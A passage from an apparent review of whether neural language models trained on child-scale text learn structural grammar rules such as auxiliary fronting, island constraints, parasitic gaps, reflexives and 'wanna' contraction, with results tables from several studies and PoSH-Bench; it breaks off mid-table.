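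If a pair never occurred, the first half of the sum is zero, and the estimate depends only on how common the second word is. The grammatical question "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" has the pairs "who is", "is crying" and "crying hurt" where the ungrammatical "\*Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" has "who crying", "crying is" and "is hurt". Only "who is" occurred in the training text. The two pairs ending in "crying" therefore get equal estimates, as do the two ending in "hurt", and these cancel when the sentences are compared. The remaining estimates are 0.00135 for "who is" and 0.00007 for "crying is", which makes the grammatical sentence about 19 times as probable.

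The pair "who is" or "that is" accounted for 80 of the 87 correct choices. But in the training text these pairs never came from relative clauses, only from questions such as "Who is in there?" and sentences such as "That is a rose". The model succeeded because English uses the same words for different purposes, which Kam and colleagues called "in a sense a lucky fluke". They then removed the coincidence by giving relative "who" and "that" separate labels, and tried other kinds of question.

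| Test | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original kind of question | 87 | 13 | 0 |
| The same, with relative "who" and "that" labelled separately | 18 | 36 | 46 |
| "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| Dutch questions, after training on speech to Dutch children | 32.5 | 55 | 12.5 |

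A learner that had acquired the structural rule would handle all of these questions, because the same rule applies to each. As Kam and colleagues noted, the failures show only that counts of word pairs are not enough. They added that the more powerful models reported up to then, including neural networks, had succeeded only on the original kind of question, where word pairs were enough.

### Which rule networks prefer when the data fit both

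McCoy and colleagues deliberately left the decisive questions out of the training data. They first published on the task in 2018 and reported a much larger set of experiments in 2020. They used a small artificial grammar with a vocabulary of 75 words to generate statements such as "Your zebra does read". The network had to copy each statement or turn it into a question, depending on a marker at the end. In training, it only had to copy statements with a relative clause inside the subject, so every training question fitted both rules.

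The researchers then had the networks form questions from statements such as "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". The structural rule gives a question beginning with "Do", and the linear rule gives one beginning with "Don't". The score is the share of questions that began with the main clause's auxiliary. Most networks began nearly all their other questions with the first auxiliary, so a score near 0 means a network followed the linear rule. The table gives the median score across 100 copies of each network.

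| Network | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | Did not learn the task | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GRU | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The simple recurrent network is the type Lewis and Elman used, and a GRU (gated recurrent unit) is similar to an LSTM but has fewer gates. Attention gives the network access to every word of the statement while it produces the question, instead of a single summary. Attention can select words by position or by content. Of the eight combinations that learned the task, only two favoured the structural rule, and no simple pattern explains which two. Attention by content raised the simple network's score, and attention by position raised the GRU's. The LSTM followed the linear rule with either kind of attention.

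Some of the difference between the GRU and the LSTM comes from the range of values each can store, which is unrelated to grammar. A GRU keeps the values in its summary between −1 and 1, while some of an LSTM's can grow without limit, which makes counting easier. A network that can count words can easily track their order, which may make a linear rule easier to find. McCoy and colleagues found that limiting the LSTM's values raised its score from 0.05 to 0.43, while removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 0.78 to 0.54.

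Even the GRU's 0.78 did not reflect a general preference for structure. The researchers also trained networks to change the tense of a sentence, a task in which a verb could agree either with its subject or with the nearest noun. Only one type of network chose the structural rule in both tasks. It combined words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases, following the correct structure of each sentence, which the researchers supplied. Ordinary networks did not choose the structural rule in both tasks even when the phrases were marked in their input. Neither did an LSTM designed to work out its own nesting, which scored 0.05 on questions.

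This result supports Chomsky's inference that a learner needs a bias to settle on a rule when the data are ambiguous, because networks trained on the same sentences learned different rules depending on their design. It gives less support to the claim that children are born with the bias. The successful networks were given the phrase structure of every sentence, which a child has to discover. The artificial language, with its 75 words, also lacks most of the indirect evidence that real speech might contain.

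### Networks trained on speech to children

Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, used real speech instead of the artificial language. They removed everything the children had said from the North American English transcripts in CHILDES, which left 9.6 million words. They used 90 percent of these to train ten LSTMs and ten transformers to predict the next word.

Both designs learned the general patterns of the text well. On sentences not used in training, their average surprisal was about 4.3 bits a word, compared with 4.6 for an n-gram model that uses the four preceding words. Most of the trained networks also passed more than 90 percent of the minimal pairs for the grammatical patterns in Zorro, which does not cover yes/no questions.

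The researchers then gave the networks six versions of each question. For the statement "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the versions were:

| Auxiliary placed at the front | Auxiliary removed from its old position | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Main clause's | Main clause's | Did the dog who has seen a boy try? |
| Main clause's | Neither | \*Did the dog who has seen a boy did try? |
| Main clause's | First | \*Did the dog who seen a boy did try? |
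| First | Main clause's | \*Has the dog who has seen a boy try? |
| First | First | \*Has the dog who seen a boy did try? |
| First | Neither | \*Has the dog who has seen a boy did try? |

The first version is correct. The second is wrong but still refers only to structure, and it resembles the children's most common error. The LSTMs preferred one of these two in 26 percent of cases and the transformers in 27 percent, both below the 33 percent expected by chance. The correct question was the second least often preferred of the six.

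The networks most often preferred questions like "\*Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which differs from the correct question only in its first word. Each stretch of a few words sounds fine, but "has" should go with "tried" at the other end of the sentence, and the networks did not reliably connect the two across the relative clause. This suggests that they had learned how words fit with their neighbours better than how an auxiliary fits with its verb. Children in Crain and Nakayama's study had trouble with the same questions but made different errors.

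The structural rule relates a question to a statement, but this test looks only at questions. Yedetore and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which the networks received a statement and had to produce the question. The networks trained on 10,870 pairs derived from real yes/no questions in CHILDES, and some had first learned to predict the next word in the whole corpus. Nearly every network got the first word right on ordinary new questions. On decisive ones, both the LSTMs and the transformers followed the linear rule more often than the structural one. The earlier training on the whole corpus made the LSTMs follow the structural rule slightly more often and the transformers less often.

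The networks' choices depended on which auxiliaries a sentence contained, so they had not exactly learned the linear rule either. For some pairs of auxiliaries, they usually picked the first. For others, they usually picked the same word wherever it stood, and for still others they began with an auxiliary that was not in the statement. Chomsky's argument usually sets the structural rule against the linear one, but for these networks, habits tied to particular words were among the more serious alternatives. Children who avoid the linear rule must also be avoiding these habits.

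Yedetore and colleagues think the results favour the view that only a learner with a structural bias can succeed. LSTMs and transformers are the best general-purpose learners of word patterns available, so they should have found the rule if speech to children contained clear evidence for it. But the training set had only 8.5 million words, while the researchers estimate that American children hear 10 to 33 million by age three. All the children Crain and Nakayama tested were older than that. The networks also learned only from text.

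Large models handle such questions well, which suggests that network design is not the obstacle. Yedetore and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which models trained on large internet corpora did well on them, though with different designs and tests. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 judged these questions with 100 percent accuracy in English and Norwegian. But its example of a faulty question is "\*Had the boy who is crying will go outside?" The linear rule would give "\*Is the boy who crying will go outside?", so rejecting the paper's example does not show that a model has rejected the linear rule. These models were also trained on far more words than any child hears.

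### What moved networks toward the structural rule

Since 2023 several teams have obtained different results by changing how the network learns. Shikhar Murty and colleagues (2023) kept training transformers on a synthetic dataset long after they had mastered its ordinary sentences. Children do not get such repetition, but the networks eventually shifted to the structural rule after seeing only ambiguous sentences.

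Kabir Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sentences that were also synthetic, but changed the training objective. In McCoy and colleagues' task, a network learns only from mistakes in the sentence it produces. The transformers instead learned to predict every word, including those of the original statement, and they favoured the structural rule. The objective can't be the whole explanation, because Yedetore and colleagues had already used next-word prediction on real speech to children, in both of their experiments, and their networks did not learn the rule.

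One likely reason for the difference is how often relative clauses appear in the input. The artificial grammar routinely produces statements with a relative clause inside the subject, so a network trained to predict their words gets plenty of practice in matching an auxiliary to its verb across the clause. In the speech to one-year-olds that Kam and colleagues searched, only 19 relative clauses in 9,643 utterances began with a word like "who" or "that", and some of those would not have been inside subjects. A 2025 study by Tian Qin and colleagues also supports this explanation. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that how deeply clauses are nested in the training text affects whether networks generalize structurally.

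Other researchers have given networks information about meaning. Yedetore and Najoung Kim (2024) trained transformers on sentences paired with representations of their meaning, and these networks favoured the structural rule more than networks trained on the sentences alone. Fitz and Chang (2017) built a network that learns to put messages into words. It learned to produce complex questions without seeing any correct examples, and while learning it doubled auxiliaries about as often as children do. Both studies used synthetic data.

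Children have some access to meaning, so these experiments may be closer to real learning than ones that use text alone. If children's thoughts already separate the main point, that a boy is hungry, from the detail that identifies him, the structure might come from thought and need not be specific to language. But the researchers built that separation into the messages, whereas a child watching a scene has to work out what a speaker means and may need some grammar to do so.

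Researchers can also change the network's memory. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) adds a stack, a store where the last item added is the first removed, and tests the networks on McCoy and colleagues' question task and a German version of it. A stack suits nested phrases because a program can set aside an unfinished main clause, process the relative clause, and then return to the main clause. It suits nested brackets in arithmetic just as well, so a structural bias that came from a stack would not be specific to language. The sentences in this study were also synthetic.

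Of these positive results, only Reali and Christiansen's came from real speech to children, and a coincidence of English explains most of it. Yang and colleagues reviewed the modelling of questions in 2026 and likewise found that most successes depended on synthetic data. They trained their own networks to predict the next word in 10 to 100 million words of mixed speech and simple writing, and tested them on yes/no questions and three other rules. Yamaguchi and colleagues still reported in 2026 that networks trained on small, child-like corpora fail to learn structural rules, but their own experiments tested subject-verb agreement rather than questions.

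## Wh-questions and island constraints

Questions with "who" or "what" front an auxiliary, like yes/no questions, but they also front the question word. In "Who did the teacher like?", listeners understand "who" as the object of "like", although English objects normally follow the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty position after "like" the gap:

Who did the teacher like \_\_\_?

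Fillers and gaps also occur in embedded questions ("I know who the teacher liked \_\_\_"), relative clauses ("the robot that the student made \_\_\_") and topicalization, which puts a phrase first to make it the topic ("This robot, the student made \_\_\_"). A filler and its gap can be several clauses apart, as in "I know what the guide said his friend saw the lion devour \_\_\_".

Some phrases, however, may not contain a gap whose filler lies outside them. "\*I know what the guide saw the lion that devoured \_\_\_" is ungrammatical, although a listener can guess it means that the guide saw a lion that had devoured something and that the speaker knows what it was. The linguist John Robert Ross described many such phrases in 1967 and called them islands.

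### Why islands favour nativism

English has about a dozen kinds of island with no obvious common feature, and similar ones appear in unrelated languages. Children who grow up with the same language end up with much the same islands, although hardly anyone tells them that a gap is in the wrong place.

Children hear plenty of evidence that fillers go with gaps, but they lack direct evidence about where gaps can't go. In a hand-annotated sample of 56,461 utterances to children, about 8 percent were questions with an object gap, like "Who did the teacher like?" Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *What Exactly do Children Receive in Language Acquisition?*, used software to find filler-gap sentences in 57 English collections from CHILDES. Main-clause questions were roughly ten times as common as embedded questions or relative clauses.

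As with yes/no questions, a child who rejected every unheard pattern would reject good ones too. "Who did you say that Sue loves \_\_\_?" is grammatical in English, while "\*Who did you say that \_\_\_ loves Sue?" is not, because a subject gap can't directly follow "that". Ziv and colleagues cite counts from 11,308 utterances to children:

| | Clause without "that" | Clause with "that" |
|---|---|---|
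| Gap in subject position | 13 | 0 |
| Gap elsewhere | 159 | 2 |

The child has to accept a pattern that occurred twice and reject one that never occurred. If "that" were equally rare with both kinds of gap, this sample should contain only 13 × 2/159, or about 0.16, subject gaps after "that", so finding none means little. But by age five a child has heard more than a hundred times as much speech, which should include at least 16 of these sentences if they were grammatical, so their absence would be informative. The estimate rests on two examples, and the inference works only for a child who already tracks subject gaps and clauses with "that" separately. Nativists can argue that innate knowledge leads the child to do this.

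Some linguists deny that islands belong to grammar. They attribute islands to limits on memory or to the way speakers use certain phrases for background information, much as Pinker suggested for relative clauses in yes/no questions. On that view, children may have no island rule to learn.

Lisa Pearl and Jon Sprouse (2013) built a simulated learner to show how children might acquire island constraints from speech. For each gap, the learner lists the phrases that enclose it, from the whole sentence inward. It rates a new sentence by how often each sequence of three consecutive phrases on that list occurred in its input. After training on speech to children, the learner broadly reproduced adults' judgments. But its input was already divided into labelled phrases, so the result does not show how a child discovers the phrases. A neural network given only words does not receive these divisions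 or labels.

### Crossing fillers with gaps

A single comparison can mislead, because a network might dislike "devoured yesterday" in any context. Researchers therefore use sets of four sentences that differ in whether they have a filler and whether they have a gap:

| | Gap | No gap |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | I know what the lion devoured \_\_\_ yesterday. | \*I know what the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday. |
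| No filler | \*I know that the lion devoured \_\_\_ yesterday. | I know that the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday. |

In the first column, "yesterday" reveals the gap, and a network that connects fillers with gaps should find it less surprising after "what" than after "that". In the second column, it should find "the gazelle" more surprising after "what". With S for the surprisal of the word or phrase that reveals whether there is a gap, the two effects combine into one number, the filler–gap interaction:

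interaction = [S(filler, no gap) − S(no filler, no gap)] − [S(filler, gap) − S(no filler, gap)]

Suppose "the gazelle" has a surprisal of 9 bits after "what" and 7 after "that", while "yesterday" has 6 and 10. The interaction is (9 − 7) − (6 − 10), or 6 bits. A network that ignores the filler scores zero. The first difference is usually smaller in size than the second because "the gazelle" doesn't yet make the sentence ungrammatical, since it could continue as "I know what the lion devoured the gazelle with."

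A filler outside an island should not affect how likely a gap is inside it. A network that has learned the island constraint should therefore have an interaction between filler and gap that is near zero inside the island and large in a similar sentence without the island.

### The evidence that networks learn islands

Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2022), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, applied this design to four neural networks. Two were LSTMs, one trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia and the other on about a billion words of news. The other two were GPT-2 and GPT-3. The baseline was an n-gram model that based its predictions on the previous four words.

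All four networks learned the basic dependency, but the n-gram model did not. The networks still predicted a gap when the filler was up to five clauses away, though less strongly as the distance grew. Such deeply embedded sentences are rare in speech to children. Wilcox and colleagues found only nine with four layers of embedding among about 100,000.

They then tested seven kinds of island. A network passed the relative test if its interaction was significantly smaller inside the island than in a matching sentence without one.

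| Island | Example | Networks that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Adjunct (an added clause of time or reason) | \*I know what the patron got mad after the librarian moved \_\_\_. | 4 of 4 |
| Complex noun phrase (a noun with its own clause) | \*I know what the actress bought the painting that depicted \_\_\_ yesterday. | 4 of 4 |
| Coordination (one half of a phrase with "and") | \*I know what the man bought \_\_\_ and the painting. | 4 of 4 |
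| Wh-island (a clause with "whether") | \*I know who Alex said whether your friend insulted \_\_\_ yesterday. | 4 of 4 |
| Left branch (a modifier without its noun) | \*I know how expensive you bought \_\_\_ a car last week. | 3 of 4 |
| Subject (a phrase inside the subject) | \*I know who the painting by \_\_\_ fetched a high price. | 3 of 4 |
| Sentential subject (a clause as subject) | \*I know who for the seniors to defeat \_\_\_ will be trivial. | 2 of 4 |

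A network might appear sensitive to island constraints only because it loses track of everything in a complicated sentence. To check, the researchers measured whether "the actress" made a network more likely to predict "her" than "his" later in the sentence. The effect persisted inside islands, so the networks could carry other information into them. The researchers did not run this check on left-branch islands because they could not build a matching sentence.

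With two versions of the complex noun phrase, the networks passed 28 of 32 relative tests. On absolute tests, which required the filler's effect to be indistinguishable from zero inside the island, they passed only 42 of 64. Many of the networks had therefore learned that gaps are less likely in islands without learning to rule them out. Results also changed between versions of the experiment. *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018) reported that both LSTMs failed on subject islands, but the news-trained one passed the later relative test.

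Wilcox and colleagues concluded that the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument fails for these structures. As they state it, the argument depends on the premise that no general-purpose learner favours the correct rule over its rivals, and their networks had no evident bias towards the grammar of human languages. They allowed that the similarity of islands across languages might still have to be explained by something innate.

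They answered the objection about training size by pointing out that the Wikipedia LSTM did about as well as GPT-3. But the LSTM's 90 million training tokens amount to between eight and twenty years of speech. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, cite evidence that children respond to fillers and gaps in general at about 18 months and understand constraints on gaps at three to five years. The experiment is good evidence that text contains information about islands, but it doesn't show that a four-year-old has heard enough speech to learn them.

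### When a second gap rescues the first

Lan and colleagues objected that the seven tests left out the harder part of what speakers know. Sometimes a gap inside an island becomes acceptable because there is another gap outside it:

\*I know who [John's talking to \_\_\_] is going to annoy you soon.

I know who [John's talking to \_\_\_] is going to annoy \_\_\_ soon.

The first gap is inside the subject, which is an island. In the second sentence, "who" is both the person John is talking to and the person who will be annoyed. Linguists call the first gap parasitic, because it depends on the other one. Phrases joined by "and" behave in a similar way:

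\*I know who John [met \_\_\_ recently] and [is going to annoy you soon].

I know who John [met \_\_\_ recently] and [is going to annoy \_\_\_ soon].

Linguists call this across-the-board movement because the filler must have a gap in both halves. A learner who knew only that islands can't contain gaps would reject both grammatical sentences.

Wilcox and colleagues had considered parasitic gaps and replied that their test sentences contained no second gap that could license one. This defends their tests, but speakers know both the island constraints and their exceptions, so the conclusion about children's input has to cover both.

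Lan and colleagues tested seven networks: the LSTM and the transformer that Yedetore and colleagues had trained on speech to children, an LSTM and a transformer trained on Wikipedia, GPT-2, GPT-3, and the open model GPT-J, which was trained on 402 billion tokens. They used templates to generate 8,064 sentence sets for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement. Their paper went online in 2024, and Tel Aviv University's *New article by Prof. Roni Katzir* (2026) announced its publication in *Linguistic Inquiry*.

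The first test compared the probabilities of "soon" and "you" after "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy". A network passed if it gave "soon" a higher probability by any margin. GPT-3 failed on 59 percent of the parasitic-gap sets and 28 percent of the across-the-board sets. The other six networks each failed on at least 82 percent and 70 percent, respectively. Choosing at random would have failed about half the time, so the smaller networks usually gave the ungrammatical sentences higher probability.

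One reason could be that "annoy you" is a common phrase. The second test controlled for this with sentences that had no filler, such as "I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy you soon." A network passed if "soon" was more likely relative to "you" with "who" than with "that" (an interaction above zero), even if "you" was more likely in both cases. Nearly all the networks did better on this test, but only GPT-3 and GPT-J scored convincingly high. GPT-2 stayed below 80 percent, and the networks with less training text scored much lower.

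On parasitic gaps, the Wikipedia transformer passed the controlled test only 14 percent of the time. A network that had learned nothing about fillers should have scored about 50 percent. The low score suggests that the transformer had learned a rule that led to wrong predictions, perhaps that each filler has only one gap. A network with that rule would identify the gap after "talking to" and not predict another. Most sentences support the rule, which makes it a more serious rival than the simple ban on gaps in islands.

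### Does retraining show that the input is poor?

To see whether the training text was the problem, Lan and colleagues added 200 sentences to the Wikipedia text and retrained the transformer. The additions included sentences such as "I know who John saw yesterday and kissed today." The test sentences were more complex, with phrases such as "is going to" or an extra clause before the final verb. The table gives the percentage of sets the network passed.

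| Pattern and test | Wikipedia alone | With 200 added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Across-the-board, first test | 13.7 | 35.8 |
| Across-the-board, controlled test | 56.7 | 97.2 |
| Parasitic gaps, first test | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Parasitic gaps, controlled test | 14.4 | 65.5 |

They took the gains as tentative support for the poverty of the stimulus. The gains rule out one explanation, that the network could not respond to such evidence at all, but are far from showing that ordinary input is too poor.

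For parasitic gaps, retraining made the network more likely to predict a gap after "annoy" when there was a filler, but it still favoured the ungrammatical sentence in about 95 percent of sets. The added sentences began with "I know who John", like the test sentences, so the network may have learned something about sentences of that form. The researchers retrained only one copy of the network, and copies of the same design can generalize differently.

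Other retraining work suggests that networks don't easily transfer what they learn from one construction to another. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) added examples of topicalization, or of sentences like "It was this robot that the student made", to an LSTM's training text. According to Desai and Nair, this did not improve its performance on other constructions with fillers and gaps. A learner that treats each construction separately needs direct examples of parasitic gaps, while one that connects them might learn from the wh-questions and relative clauses it already hears. The network's need for extra sentences may therefore come from how it generalizes, and Lan and colleagues accept that the original text might contain other evidence that a better learner could use.

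The amount of extra evidence was also small. At about 27 tokens a sentence, 90 million tokens of Wikipedia contain about 3.3 million sentences, so the additions made up one sentence in 16,500. At that rate, a child who hears 6 million utterances would hear about 360 such sentences, a fifth of the number of decisive questions expected from the speech to Nina. Finding out whether children hear fewer sentences with linked gaps than this would require counting them, and the software that Zhou and colleagues built does not search for them. The argument also needs evidence that children acquire parasitic gaps, and at what age, because someone who learns the pattern at fifteen has had far more input than a five-year-old.

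### What very large models learn

Ziv and colleagues retested eight networks with a wider range of vocabulary than in the first test and 10,000 sentence pairs for each of three patterns: parasitic gaps, across-the-board movement, and the ban on subject gaps after "that". Only LLaMA, which was trained on the equivalent of some 820,000 years of speech at 30,000 words a day, usually favoured the grammatical sentence. The seven networks that failed included BERT and two trained on BabyLM text, one on 10 million words and the other on 100 million.

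The retest leaves out the control for common phrases that raised almost every network's score in the earlier study. The test of the third pattern has a similar weakness, because it compares a verb such as "loves" with a name such as "Sue", and the result depends partly on how common each word is. The scores therefore probably understate the smaller networks' ability, although the control does not always lead to a high score, as the Wikipedia transformer's 14 percent shows.

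Larger models do better still. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (December 2025) tested GPT-4 and a 405-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3 by having them rate sentences from 1 to 5. GPT-4's ratings matched the expected ones on all the English parasitic-gap items and 83 percent of the English items with across-the-board movement, but on only 29 percent of the Norwegian across-the-board items.

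The study used only 80 sentence sets across two languages and three constructions. Its answer key is also inconsistent. It classifies "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" as ungrammatical when describing the method, but as generally well formed when discussing the results. The second classification is right, because "it" takes the place of the optional parasitic gap. Asking a chat model for a rating also tests something different from measuring the probability it assigns to a word, because developers train chat models further on human instructions. Ziv and colleagues suggest that newer chat models may handle gaps after "that" partly because their training text includes linguistics papers on the subject. Parasitic gaps also have a large literature, so the same may be true of them.

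There is evidence that large models' success with islands goes beyond repeating textbook examples. Most speakers accept "I know what she looked down and saw \_\_\_" but find "I know what she hates art and loves \_\_\_" odd, though both have a gap in only one half of the phrase joined by "and". *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) compared people's ratings of 33 such phrases with the filler–gap interaction in 25 models and found correlations from 0.54 to 0.80.

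They then tested three of the models with causal interventions, copying part of a network's internal state from one sentence into another to see whether its prediction changed. They first found the part of the state that leads a network to predict a gap in ordinary embedded questions. Changing that part also affected the predictions for phrases with "and", more strongly where the network treated the gap as acceptable. So the networks appear to use one general mechanism for gaps and to block it, to varying degrees, in islands.

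The finding also complicates the nativist case. If acceptability depends on whether the two actions form a sequence, as looking down and seeing do, a blanket ban on gaps in one half of a coordination misdescribes what speakers know. Boguraev and Mahowald propose that "and" works differently in the two cases, expressing sequence or purpose in one and simple addition in the other. A child might learn that difference from meaning. But the models were all trained on far more language than a child hears, and the researchers say this should moderate any claim about the poverty of the stimulus. Together with LLaMA's success, the result is evidence against the strong claim that no amount of input would be enough.

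### What child-scale models learn

The weak claim depends on networks trained on much less text. In *Mind the Gap*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 networks on 10 and 100 million words of BabyLM text and tested four constructions with the four-sentence design. The network trained on 10 million words showed no significant sign of learning the dependency in any of them. The network trained on 100 million words learned to connect a filler with an object gap, even across a long relative clause. It also learned wh-islands by one of two measures, but treated adjunct islands like ordinary clauses.

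The larger network did not significantly penalize an extra gap, as in "\*John knows who \_\_\_ found \_\_\_ in the alley", so it seems not to have firmly learned that each filler has only one gap. ConcreteGPT, a successful BabyLM entry trained on 10 million words ordered from concrete to abstract, connected fillers with gaps in the wh-island sentences but ignored the island. BabbleGPT, another successful entry, was trained on 100 million words converted to speech sounds and ignored both kinds of island.

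Each construction had only 20 test items, so the smaller network may have learned something too weak for the statistics to detect. Even the standard GPT-2, trained on billions of words, was inconsistent on these tests. The results therefore don't clearly separate networks trained on enough text from those trained on too little.

Clause embedding alone may also produce an apparent island effect. McInnerney (2025), in *Transformer Modeling of Syntactic Island Conditions across Training*, therefore compares gaps in islands with gaps in other embedded clauses. According to Chang and colleagues' summary of the results, transformers show some island effects, but only after training on far more language than a child could hear. The next section covers Yang and colleagues' tests on child-scale text, which also include islands.

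Desai and Nair used causal interventions like those of Boguraev and Mahowald to test whether what a GPT-2 network learned from wh-questions carried over to topicalization, which is almost absent from speech to children. They tested the network at several points during its training on 100 million words of BabyLM text. They found signs of a mechanism shared by the two constructions, but it varied with the particular words and took far more text to develop than children need. They conclude that models of language acquisition need language-specific biases. But as with vocabulary, a general advantage such as seeing what people are talking about could explain at least part of why children need less.

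## Four grammatical rules tested on child-scale text

Desai and Nair looked inside a network for a mechanism that wh-questions and topicalization share. Researchers can also test whether a network carries knowledge from one construction to another by ablation, which here means deleting a construction from the training text. Several teams tried this with constructions that have little part in the dispute over innateness. Yang and colleagues then applied it to four rules that nativists have relied on.

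### Learning a construction that never occurs

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) found 2,448 phrases like "a beautiful five days" among the 11.5 million utterances of the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus. They trained some transformers on the whole corpus and others on a version without those utterances. They tested both groups on 2,027 new examples that people had rated clearly acceptable. To pass an example, a transformer had to score it higher than four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a beautiful days", so guessing would succeed 6.25 percent of the time.

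Networks trained on the whole corpus passed about 70 percent of the examples, and networks trained without the construction passed 47 percent. Two n-gram models passed none. Misra and Mahowald also made a version of the corpus in which they scrambled each instance of the construction, as in "ninety whopping a pages". Networks trained on that version scored 37 percent on the scrambled pattern and about 43 percent on the English one, which they had never seen.

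To find out where this knowledge came from, the researchers also removed sentences that treat a plural amount as a single thing, such as "a few days is all we need". This made the unseen phrases 36.5 percent less likely on average, a larger drop than removing random text caused. The phrases also became less likely when the researchers evened out a simpler pattern, that adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do.

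Abhinav Patil and colleagues (2024) extended the method to 15 constructions from BLiMP. They took about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, deleted the direct evidence for one construction at a time, and retrained the models. Accuracy generally fell only a little, so the remaining text must have contained indirect evidence, but the experiment couldn't show which sentences provided it.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for those sentences. Each training sentence pushes a network's weights in some direction. The researchers calculated that direction and compared it with the one that would most improve the network's choices on the test pairs. A sentence scored higher the more closely the two directions matched. For each construction, they set aside the direct evidence and deleted the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained, about 2.5 percent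 of the text. They then retrained the network from the same starting weights.

Deleting the sentences that helped with a construction lowered accuracy more than deleting 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 constructions and all five networks tested. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. Deleting the sentences that helped with a different construction usually had almost no effect. One of the helpful sentences for reflexives was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive but lacks the relative clause found in the test sentences. Such partial matches in structure were typically 4.7 times as common among the helpful sentences as among random ones. The losses were largest for constructions the networks had barely learned, so some of the helpful sentences may have supported only a fragile surface pattern.

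*Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) studies a preference rather than a rule. English allows both "gave the dog a bone" and "gave a bone to the dog", and speakers tend to put the shorter phrase first. The researchers trained transformers on versions of an 88-million-word corpus and measured how strongly the networks' choice between the two forms depended on the length of the recipient ("the dog") relative to the gift ("a bone"). A correlation of zero means length had no effect, and a negative correlation means the network tended to put the shorter phrase first.

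| Change to the training text | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | −0.43 |
| Each such sentence also appears in its other form | −0.33 |
| All such sentences removed | −0.24 |
| Each such sentence appears only in its other form | 0.03 |

The preference weakened without direct evidence but did not disappear. Yao and colleagues then removed these sentences and similar ones, and rearranged the phrases in all the others. Networks trained on text that put short phrases first still preferred short phrases first, while networks trained on text with long phrases first and the main word of each phrase last preferred long phrases first. So the networks were applying a general word-order pattern to a construction that was absent from their training text.

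Some results are less favourable. Yao and colleagues report that Miyu Oba and others, in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024), found indirect evidence less useful than direct evidence. The successes also concern what networks prefer or accept, whereas the hardest cases for an empiricist are forms a child must learn to reject.

### Reflexives and "wanna"

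Yang and colleagues chose question formation, islands, and two rules that come up less often in work on networks. One governs reflexives, words such as "herself" and "themselves":

The boy said the girl likes herself.

\*The boy said the girl likes himself.

The boy said the girl's dad likes himself.

\*The boy said the girl's dad likes herself.

In the first pair, "himself" fails because "the boy" is outside the reflexive's clause. In the second, "herself" fails even though "the girl" is in the same clause. A reflexive must also refer to a phrase that c-commands it, which means that the reflexive is inside whatever the phrase combines with. "The girl's dad" combines with "likes himself", but "the girl" combines only with "'s dad". Linguists call these two requirements together Principle A of binding theory.

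A child could instead suppose that a reflexive refers to the nearest noun before it. That works for "The girl hurt herself" and for most other sentences with a reflexive. Only sentences with at least two nouns or pronouns before the reflexive can distinguish between the two rules, and children hear few of them.

The other rule concerns "wanna". The position of the gap decides whether "want to" can contract:

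Who do you want to kiss \_\_\_? → Who do you wanna kiss?

Who do you want \_\_\_ to laugh? → \*Who do you wanna laugh?

In the second question "who" is the person laughing, so the gap falls between "want" and "to" and blocks the contraction. A child therefore has to learn that a silent gap prevents two neighbouring words from merging. One experiment found that by about three years and eleven months children judge such sentences as adults do, although they may keep making the error in their own speech.

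### How PoSH-Bench works

PoSH-Bench (Poverty of the Stimulus Hypothesis Benchmark) combines training text with a test. Its main corpora contain 10, 30 and 50 million words, to match low, middle and high estimates of what a child hears by age five. A fourth, with 100 million words, represents input by early adolescence. About three quarters of the text in the three smaller corpora is speech, mostly CHILDES conversations and subtitles, and the rest is simple writing such as children's stories.

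Each of the three smaller corpora comes in two versions. For one, the researchers removed every question with a relative clause attached to its subject and every sentence with two nouns or pronouns before a reflexive. For the other, they put such sentences back at their natural rate. They deliberately removed more than necessary, then read 1,000 remaining candidates for each rule and found no decisive questions and six decisive reflexives. They removed nothing for islands or "wanna", because those rules have no decisive sentences to remove. For comparison, they used Wikipedia samples with the same number of words.

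The test has nine types of minimal pair: three for islands, three for questions, two for reflexives and one for "wanna". Each type has 500 pairs, and all the words are common in both the child-like text and Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers, LSTMs and 5-gram models, which predict each word from the four before it. They trained three copies of each neural network with different random seeds. To check the pairs, they gave them to GPT-5.4, which chose the grammatical sentence more than 90 percent of the time on every type.

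These are the transformers' average scores, in percent. The networks in the first three columns were trained on text with no decisive questions or reflexives. The 100-million-word corpus was not filtered. The last column shows the original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

| Rule | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million | Original GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
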